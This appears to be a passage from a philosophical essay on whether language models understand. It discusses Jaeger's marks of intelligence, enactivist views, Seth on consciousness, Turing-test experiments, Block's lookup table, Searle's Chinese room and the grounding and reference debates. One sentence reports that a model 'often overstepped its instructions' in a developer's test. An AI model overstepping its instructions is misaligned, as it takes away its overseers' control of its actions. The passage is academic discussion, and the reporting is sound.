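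### Seven marks of general intelligence

Jaeger lists seven characteristics that he considers the minimum for general intelligence:

- reasoning
- problem solving
- learning
- using common-sense knowledge
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what one has learned

He says that only reasoning, problem solving and learning can be properly formalised, and learning only when what is learned can be stated explicitly. AI research therefore deals with these three and, in his view, cannot deal with the other four.

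He grants that algorithms outdo people at many specific tasks, such as chess, complicated scheduling, filling in missing text, and mathematical proofs with many steps. Recent results in mathematics therefore don't refute him, although they go far beyond anything available when he wrote. His more careful conclusion is that algorithms aren't agents, which is compatible with their doing excellent work. He suggests the name "intelligence augmentation" for systems that people find useful.

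But Jaeger also says that algorithms cannot compete with people where a task requires common sense or involves ambiguous or misleading information. This is a claim about performance, and one of the standard tests of it is older than language models. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen", since "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for a child. People know that an ordinary box won't fit inside a fountain pen. As Haugeland explains in the interview, a program could store the sizes of all three objects and still fail to identify size as the relevant fact. If it tried every combination of stored facts, there would be far too many to check. And if the previous sentence were "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny and the pen might be a fountain pen. Haugeland described the results of a generation of work on the problem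 as "never better than dismal".

Language models handle such sentences without searching a list of facts for the relevant one. Training has adjusted their weights so that nearby words change the vector for "pen", much as "baseball" changes the vector for "bat", and "microfilm" can change it again. Jaeger's regress is a problem for a program that must choose what to consider before it considers anything, but less of a problem for a network that has learned from examples what tends to matter. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a recent paper by an author sympathetic to the enactive approach, states that language models have effectively overcome the common-sense problem in practice. Neither this paper nor Lemelin's is an experiment, but both authors' theories would have been easier to defend if the models had failed.

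Jaeger might reply that the models get their sense of relevance from the people who wrote the training text. He may be right, but the models can still use it to produce the correct translation.

Leading models now solve most of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, which are a harder case for him because nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. He could say that a grid of coloured cells is still a small world because a designer has fixed what counts as winning. But he describes small worlds as places where nothing is hidden from the algorithm, and in these games the player has to discover what the problem is.

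Jaeger was too pessimistic about common sense and ambiguous words, but he may have been right about some situations in which a good judge would hesitate. Recognising that the available information doesn't settle a question is a different skill from choosing the likelier meaning of "pen", and the models in the experiment on news sources did poorly at it.

Jaeger ties setting one's own goals to self-manufacture, so no test of an agent's behaviour could change his mind. However many intermediate goals the agent sets while it works, he will say that its final goal came from outside. He infers from this that artificial intelligence is extremely unlikely to run free of human purposes, but that doesn't follow. A system can do what nobody wanted because its training rewarded the wrong thing. GPT-5.6 Sol often overstepped its instructions in OpenAI's test, whether or not it had a goal of its own in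 Jaeger's sense.

### The enactive dilemma

Enactive theorists long believed that nothing could use language fluently without sense-making. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that, because of language models, these theorists must now accept either that the models make sense of things without having biological bodies or that fluent language doesn't require sense-making.

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* mainly argues against *The Blind Spot* (2024), in which Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson maintain that no AI system comes close to grasping relevance. It contends that this position was persuasive largely because earlier AI failed. It adds that defenders of the position cannot comfortably separate language from sense-making, because if a system can be this competent without any lived perspective, it is harder to maintain that human thinking is tied to lived experience. The paper therefore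 recommends accepting language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body. Enactive theorists would then have to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

This proposal changes the meaning of "sense-making". If sense-making is tied to survival, a model that people can erase and reload has little to evaluate. One could replace survival with something else, such as keeping a conversation coherent, but it isn't obvious that this matters to the model. The proposal also infers sense-making from competence, which will persuade only people who already think such competence requires it.

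Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that models' fluent output reveals how far human language follows patterns, and isn't a sign of understanding. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt explains how those patterns could be enough to produce fluent output. The co-text of a sentence is the text around it, whereas its context, in the sense that matters for understanding, is the wider setting of human language use. A model has only the co-text. But people wrote that text while making sense of their lives, so its patterns carry traces of the context, and the model can use these traces to compensate remarkably well for the missing context.

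This partly answers the worry about human thinking. Sense-making would still be needed to create a language worth modelling, but a system could then produce sentences without it. Similarly, a player piano needs no ear for music because the person who made the roll had one. The explanation works well for the pet rat and the ambiguous pen, since people have written a great deal about embarrassment and boxes, but less well for the puzzle games, where a model has to find out by trial what its moves do. Durt might say that general habits of problem solving also leave patterns in text, but that stretches the idea of compensating for missing context a long way.

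Other enactive writers reject the dilemma because they don't accept that models have the competence in question. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that claims about the linguistic abilities of language models rest on two unfounded assumptions: that a language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential features a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. On the enactive view, language is something people do together, and text is only a partial record of it. This is a good reason not to say that a model has mastered English the way a speaker has. It is a weaker reason to doubt particular written results, because the bookkeeper who asked for a formula didn't need the model to participate fully in human life.

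Goddu, Noë and Thompson give a shorter and blunter reply in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024). They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. In their view, people know things, and a language model is a tool that people use. It performs our tasks and has none of its own. They add that, strictly speaking, models "do not really do anything at all".

Goddu and colleagues give the example of someone who sees lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, and then the same again. She can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the lights, or what would make them stop. They think that people acquire the idea of a cause by acting and seeing what their actions change, and that no amount of prediction can supply it.

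The example is a fair warning about systems that only learn to continue a text. It applies less well to models also trained with reinforcement learning, which are shaped by the results of their own actions. Whether they learn causes this way is a question for experiments, and calling the models tools doesn't answer it. The comparison with an abacus is also limited, because a person who uses an abacus moves every bead and has to know the method, while the bookkeeper got a working formula she may not have known how to write. One can still insist that she did the work and the chatbot did nothing, but only if "doing" means acting for reasons of one's own, a test the chatbot might well fail while still supplying her formulas.

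### Seth on consciousness and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), also treats life as central, but his claim is about consciousness. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and accepts that AI systems have it in some form. Consciousness is having any experience, such as the bitter taste of coffee. He says intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness is mainly about being. People have both, but that doesn't prove the two always go together.

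Seth bases his own view on the theory that the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the predictions. Some of these predictions concern the body itself and help the brain keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive are how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends to the metabolism of individual cells, which continually remake themselves. If experience depends on that process, a computer running a program has no experience.

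In one thought experiment, surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that behave identically. The person seems to stay conscious throughout, which suggests that consciousness doesn't depend on the material. Seth replies that such parts may be impossible. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism too.

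Seth calls this view biological naturalism, a name he takes from John Searle, who attributed minds to the causal powers of brains. He says that he has no conclusive argument for it and that it remains a minority position. In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels contrasts it with the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google that life is itself computational. If they are right, being alive wouldn't place an organism beyond what computation can do.

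Seth also argues that simulating something doesn't normally create it. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and by the same reasoning a simulated brain might experience nothing. But he makes an exception for computations, such as adding up column C. A program that simulates the addition has added the column. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the bookkeeper's formula, even if he is right that the chatbot feels nothing.

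He warns that people who assume intelligence and consciousness go together will attribute feelings to any machine that talks well. The same assumption can also lead someone who is sure that a chatbot feels nothing to conclude that it cannot be good at its job.

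## Whether behaviour or a program is enough for understanding

If a system doesn't have to be alive to understand, whether the bookkeeper's chatbot understands must depend on something else. Behaviour may be enough, in which case anything that can converse like a person who understands also understands. Or running the right program may be enough, whatever machine runs it. Philosophers have tried to refute both ideas with imaginary machines. The debate begins with a game imagined in 1950, which researchers have since played.

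### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question to replace "can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the version that later became standard, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

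Typing hides the players' voices and bodies but allows questions on almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. He also accepts that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose. He therefore meant success to count in a machine's favour, but didn't treat failure as decisive evidence against it.

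Turing took one objection from a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, you could only be sure that a machine thinks by being the machine. The same would be true of other people, but we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says that the phrase means a typical winter's day.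 Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could consistently answer like this.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of experience from machines but not from people. But we have more evidence about other people than their conversation. They also have brains like ours, so it is reasonable to suppose that their behaviour has causes similar to those of our own. We don't have that additional evidence for a machine.

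### What happened when people played the game

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a controlled version of his test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then said which was the person. One of the systems was ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules, which the researchers included to check that interrogators could detect a weak opponent. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

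| System | Judged to be the human | Interrogator right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% | 79% |

All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human. The persona added an instruction to write like an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses some slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. With it, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human significantly more often than the real people it was competing against. GPT-4.5 and Llama met Turing's forecast even without the persona, though about 25 years later than he predicted, while ELIZA fell only seven percentage points short.

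The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success, although the weights were the same and the extra instructions were to display less knowledge. That is hard to explain if the game measures understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. They don't think superficial tricks explain everything, because the winning model had to seem more human than an actual person each time, but that shows only how good it was at seeming human.

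The interrogators weren't experts either. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing to argue that a system may pass with an ordinary user and fail with an AI specialist who knows what to look for. The bookkeeper is closer to the ordinary user. If she accepts an answer as she would a knowledgeable colleague's, she has in effect passed the chatbot without examining it. Rapaport thinks that taking a model's output at face value raises the same social and moral issues whether or not the model passes. That seems right for the bookkeeper's purposes, since a model could pass as human and still get the formula wrong, as many people would.

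### Block's machine with every reply in a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine that can respond sensibly to anything an interrogator might type but has no intelligence. His example challenges the view that intelligence is this capacity. Better interrogators wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the machine would answer them sensibly too. By intelligence Block meant having thought or reason at all, so his example applies equally to the behavioural account of understanding.

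Block's programmers begin with every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep the sequences in which one party's side of the conversation makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for the whole hour.

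Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them whether he can play chess.

Unlike LOOK-UP's table of falling distances, Block's table has no gaps that an interrogator could find within the hour. Nobody can tell that the machine isn't intelligent without knowing how it produces its answers.

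Nobody could build the table, however. Suppose the vocabulary has only 10,000 words and the whole exchange is 100 words long. Each of the 100 positions can hold any of the 10⁴ words, so there are (10⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10²⁰⁰ to store, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block mentions Basic English, a simplified language with 850 words, as a way to shrink the table, but that would still leave about 10²⁹³ possible strings.

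Block replies, fairly, that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The size of the table still matters to whether a chatbot could be working this way. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens in its main pretraining stage, which is negligible beside 10⁴⁰⁰. Models do memorise some passages, but a model that responds sensibly to a wide range of new requests must be doing something besides retrieving whole replies.

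Good behaviour can therefore be strong evidence that a system isn't a lookup table. A defender of the behavioural account might then redefine intelligence as responding sensibly without an impossibly large store or search. Block points out that the defender would then be conceding his argument, because the new definition makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, one could agree with Block that the machine isn't intelligent and still judge intelligence by behaviour alone. But it is hard to find a suitable flaw in what the machine says. It couldn't discuss this morning's news, for instance, but Block answers that an intelligent person who had been on a desert island for 25 years couldn't either.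 Unless there is a better example, behaviour alone isn't enough to judge intelligence.

### Searle's Chinese room

The case against the table leaves open whether a different program would be enough for understanding. John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program would be. His immediate target was the programs of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't say so. Some enthusiasts held that the program literally understood the story.

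Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching Chinese characters by their shapes and handing certain characters back. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story and another questions, or that they call the characters he hands back answers. Eventually his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he argues that a computer following the same program doesn't either, because it has nothing more than he has.

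The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the general argument that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic: they deal with symbols according to their form.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or meaning.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as meaning nor enough to produce it.
4. So a program by itself is not enough for a mind.

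The story of the room supports step 3. Searle denied that anything thinks merely because it runs a certain program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. He thought that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff.

David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument with a recipe. Recipes are syntactic, and syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, but following a recipe can still produce a crumbly cake. Likewise, a running program is a physical process with effects that the program doesn't have when it isn't running. Searle replies that people could run any program with water pipes, or with stones and a roll of toilet paper. If one of these systems understood Chinese and another didn't, the program couldn't explain the difference. This reply works only if we already agree that the pipes understand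 nothing, and not all of his critics do.

### The replies to Searle

Searle's paper answers several objections, of which the systems reply is the best known. According to this reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and the whole system does understand. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything and does the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

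But the man could contain a system that understands without understanding anything himself. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The philosopher David Cole points out that the answers wouldn't be Searle's and would express none of his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so asking Searle won't settle whether anyone does. Searle complains that critics who make the systems reply just assume that the system understands. He is right that they haven't proved it, but they don't need to prove it to block his inference from the man to the system, and on that narrower point they have the better argument.

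The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. In response, Searle imagines himself inside the robot's head. The camera's output reaches him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know that either is happening. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the example shows only that a man in the head is the wrong link between symbols and the world, and that another link might work. Searle had already noticed that anyone who requires a camera admits that the program alone isn't enough. The robot reply therefore doesn't refute his official conclusion, but shifts the dispute to grounding.

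According to the brain-simulator reply, the program could copy every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. If the speaker understands the story, it is hard to see why the program wouldn't. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce thought.

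The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle could appeal to his own ignorance of Chinese in the original room. In this version, the man at the valves only helps the plumbing work, so the example relies on our feeling that plumbing can't understand. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answers that the same approach would show that brains don't understand either, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. This exchange doesn't settle the question, because people who already believe that organisation produces minds will attribute understanding to the pipes, and everyone else will think that conclusion refutes the belief.

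### A network without a rulebook

Schank's team wrote their program's knowledge of restaurants by hand. A language model has no handwritten rules about restaurants, and the people who trained it may not know how it answers a question about hamburgers.

Searle didn't think such differences mattered, because he claimed that his argument covered any purely formal procedure. In a version of the room adapted to a language model, he gets a list of weights instead of a rulebook. He converts each piece of Chinese text into numbers, multiplies and adds as instructed, and uses the resulting probabilities to choose what to hand back. If the model has 100 billion weights and uses each one for one multiplication and one addition per token, then at one operation a second he would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. He wouldn't have learned any Chinese by the end. Step 1 therefore applies to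 a trained network at the level of arithmetic.

Step 3 is persuasive because we picture the man matching one meaningless shape to another. That picture fits a network less well, because the network's arithmetic operates on vectors that already reflect how the passage uses each word. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland and Andy Clark agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought he was wrong about networks. The Churchlands compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker adds that the magnet moves too slowly to produce visible light, and that Searle has likewise slowed a computation down until it no longer looks like understanding.

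The comparison gives us good reason to distrust our reaction to a man who takes 6,000 years to produce a token, but no reason to think that the network understands. For that we would need to know what its internal states represent and how it uses them, and Searle would say that even a detailed answer describes only more syntax. Asking the model doesn't help either. In 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, but minutes later, when the questioner brought up Searle, it replied that it didn't truly understand meaning.

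### Functionalism

Functionalists reject step 3 for programs with the right organisation. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, just as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. The view explains why we could accept that creatures very unlike us have minds. Block, who has doubts about functionalism, describes Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy. If we discovered that they process information differently from us, it would be chauvinistic to decide that they weren't intelligent after all.

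Functionalism is more demanding than the behavioural account. A functionalist can agree that Block's machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because a search through a table contains nothing that plays the roles of beliefs, inferences and intentions. A functionalist can also doubt that the bookkeeper's chatbot understands her spreadsheet. To understand it, the chatbot would need internal states that do roughly what her beliefs about column C do, for example combining with other beliefs and changing when she finds an error. Correct formulas are some evidence that the chatbot has such states, but they don't prove it.

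In 1978, Block objected to functionalism by imagining the population of China doing the work of a brain. Each person has a list of telephone numbers and calls them whenever their own phone rings, so the pattern of calls matches the pattern of neurons firing in the brain of someone in pain. According to functionalism, the country as a whole should be in pain, even if every caller feels fine. Many people find this incredible. Cole answers by imagining a brain whose neurons are each conscious. Those neurons would find it equally incredible that their combined activity produced a person who understands English. Our intuitions about parts and wholes are unreliable here. Block's example is also more troubling for pain than for understanding, because pain has to feel like something and it is less obvious that understanding does.

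### Understanding without consciousness

*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) argues for that last possibility. It separates the structure of meaning (the relations between concepts in different contexts) from the conscious experience of grasping it, and claims that Searle confuses the two. The paper holds that a system understands if it produces and responds to language in ways that are sensitive to this structure, and argues that language models do.

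One of their examples is the mathematical concept of a group, which came from Évariste Galois's work. After he introduced it, there were still facts about groups that nobody had thought of, which later mathematicians discovered. The structure of the concept therefore goes beyond what anyone has consciously experienced. They also argue that the mathematics of quantum theory describes how meanings combine and depend on context, in both people and models. They don't claim that brains or chatbots are quantum computers.

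The group example shows that meaning can exist without anyone being conscious of it at the time, but not that something can understand the meaning without being conscious. A textbook on group theory contains much of the structure but doesn't understand it. A model, unlike a textbook, responds to new questions, but citing those responses as evidence of understanding replaces the original argument, which relied on the independence of meaning. Someone like Roger Penrose, who holds that understanding in the ordinary sense requires awareness, will say that the responses show only competence.

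Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also concede a surprising amount to Searle. They agree that his original room doesn't understand Chinese, because its primitive rulebook contains no model of how meanings are related. Such a rulebook might cope with restaurant stories, but it could hardly match a native speaker in open conversation. That would require either an impossible lookup table or rules that capture how the language works. If the rules did capture that, then by the pair's own standard the room should understand, whatever the man inside it feels.

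If understanding requires conscious experience, but that experience makes no difference to what anyone says or does, then no conversation can reveal whether it is present. One can define understanding this way, and many people would say the definition fits what they value in their own minds, but a lack of understanding in this sense wouldn't cause any wrong answers.

Searle deliberately gave his argument the same consequence. The people outside his room receive answers as good as a native speaker's, because if the answers were poor, the example would be no objection to judging by behaviour. Anyone who accepts the example therefore accepts that competence is possible without understanding. The bookkeeper's friend may cite Searle to show that the chatbot doesn't understand a word, but needs other evidence to persuade the bookkeeper that its next formula will be wrong.

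## Whether meaning can be learned from text

Unlike Searle's argument, a related one gives the bookkeeper a reason to expect wrong answers. According to this argument, a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about, and will eventually make mistakes because of this.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a word and finds a string of characters, then looks those up and finds more characters, without ever learning what any of them mean. A person who already knew some Chinese could use the dictionary because she would already connect a few of the words to things. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how the symbols inside a system can have meanings of their own, and not just meanings that people read into them.

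Harnad was less pessimistic than Searle. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that he was asking about the meaning of symbols, not about understanding, and that he thought the problem had a solution. He proposed linking the symbols to representations that come from the senses, perhaps with the help of a neural network. A language model trained only on text has the network but no senses. Its vectors reflect how people use words, so they are less arbitrary than the characters in the dictionary, but at first sight the model only relates numbers to other numbers, as the dictionary relates symbols to other symbols.

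The best-known version of the argument as applied to language models is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Bender and Koller call anything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, which is what a speaker intends to communicate. Understanding is working out that intention from the form. When someone says "Open the window!", the intention concerns an actual window. Words also have a conventional meaning that stays the same from one use to the next, but a listener usually needs more than that. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that he wants you to put your hand inside your coat.

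Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

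While A chats about her day, the octopus does well, because such messages mainly keep people company. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot build anything. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B tends to answer similar messages that way. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, which would have exposed it if the bear hadn't killed A.

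Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping wouldn't help, because what is missing is a different kind of information. They give the example of a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs. It would be unfair to ask this model what a program will output, and they think it is equally unfair to expect a model trained on English text to know what English is about.

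The story contains a claim about meaning and a prediction, and the prediction has failed. In 2019 Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, an early language model, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, models often gave plausible answers to questions like the catapult one. Bender and Koller had considered that an octopus might give convincing replies forever, but they thought it would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. The arithmetic of Block's table showed that models don't work by retrieving memorised replies.

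In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, therefore, the castaways may never notice the switch, and the question is whether the octopus's messages mean anything even then. This makes the example more robust, but nobody can now use it to predict a bad answer. Lemelin's reading of Haugeland's example had the same benefit and the same drawback. In both versions of the octopus story, if you put a coconut, a mango and a stone in front of the octopus, it couldn't tell you which was the coconut, unlike the castaways.

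### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question premise 1. They object that many meaningful expressions, such as "aphid-sized accordion", refer to nothing, and that even for concrete words the referent often isn't what matters. A country could make its postage stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large parcels, and we would still recognise them as stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The word gets its meaning from its connections to "pay", "letter" and "deliver", and when people began paying by credit card, the meaning of "stamp" adjusted without anyone having to redefine it.

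On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning is the role it plays among other concepts. Most people can't say what force and mass ultimately are, but f = m · a still means something to them because they know how the terms are related. Text contains many clues to these relations because people used the concepts when they wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They count reference as part of a word's role, but an optional part. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it may know a lot of other things about coconuts, much as people knew something about water before they knew it was H₂O.

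The theory requires more than similar vectors for similar words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that it has traditionally also required sensitivity to which conclusions follow from which statements and to how concepts combine. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), even theories that base meaning on inference need some connection between language and the world, such as the link between seeing a cat and being prepared to say "this is a cat".

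In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that relations can never be enough to fix meaning. They consider the word "and", the easiest case for the theory that relations are enough. Someone who uses "and" properly infers a conjunction from two statements, and either statement from the conjunction. But an electrical AND-gate has the same pattern, because its output is on exactly when both inputs are on, and nobody thinks the gate means "and". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if what it joins are already statements. They then imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English, so the weights cannot determine which of the two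 languages the model is writing.

The AND-gate is weaker evidence than it seems. Many things match its pattern because the whole pattern fits in a table with four rows. A language has many thousands of words, and their relations constrain one another. If "coconut" meant violin and the statistics stayed the same, people would have to keep writing that violins grow on palm trees and contain milk, unless all the other words had changed meaning to match. The statistics of English result largely from the things English speakers talk about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) builds on this idea and suggests that grounding may require only the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way.

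The condition "caused in the right way" is necessary. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have written the same sentences about "water", yet their words referred to different liquids. Neither patterns in the text nor anything in the people's heads could distinguish the two, so if this counts against language models, it also counts against everyone who lived before modern chemistry.

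### Words with a history

Putnam concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on its history. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this to premise 2. They describe ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke who sends you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

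Luke has never met Peano, and all he knows about him comes from one mistaken article. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. But it refers to Peano, because Luke picked up the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

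Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's training data also consist of words with histories, not bare form, and that these histories may be enough to make the model's words refer even if the model has no access to them. This is only a partial reply to the octopus argument, because it concerns whether a model's words are connected to anything, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words are connected to. The octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't pick one out.

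Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community whose history counts, though they think it looks more like Luke than like the ants. They end by imagining Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that he controls with his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to answer messages normally, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because Izzy is a human who wants to get out.

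Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke, a philosopher who helped develop the historical view. He said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be using it to refer to the emperor. The speaker's intention also determines which meaning an ambiguous word has. Suppose Sita thinks she sees a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, even if everyone else present took her to mean the equipment.

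The intentions need not be elaborate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that a person has separate internal concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that one of them leads her to say "bat". They deny that models have anything similar, partly because the letters b, a, t receive the same vector whichever is meant. But this is true only of the starting vector, which later layers revise to fit the sentence. It is debatable whether the revised states count as implicit intentions, and researchers would have to examine trained models to find out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models can have beliefs only about tokens because they are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, which is another case of the redescription fallacy.

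In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models may inherit reference from human writers but finds this historical account incomplete. A historical chain linking a name to a city doesn't explain how a model keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas during a conversation. To explain that, the inherited connections must have left some usable trace in the model's weights and internal states.

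### Vectors that track the world

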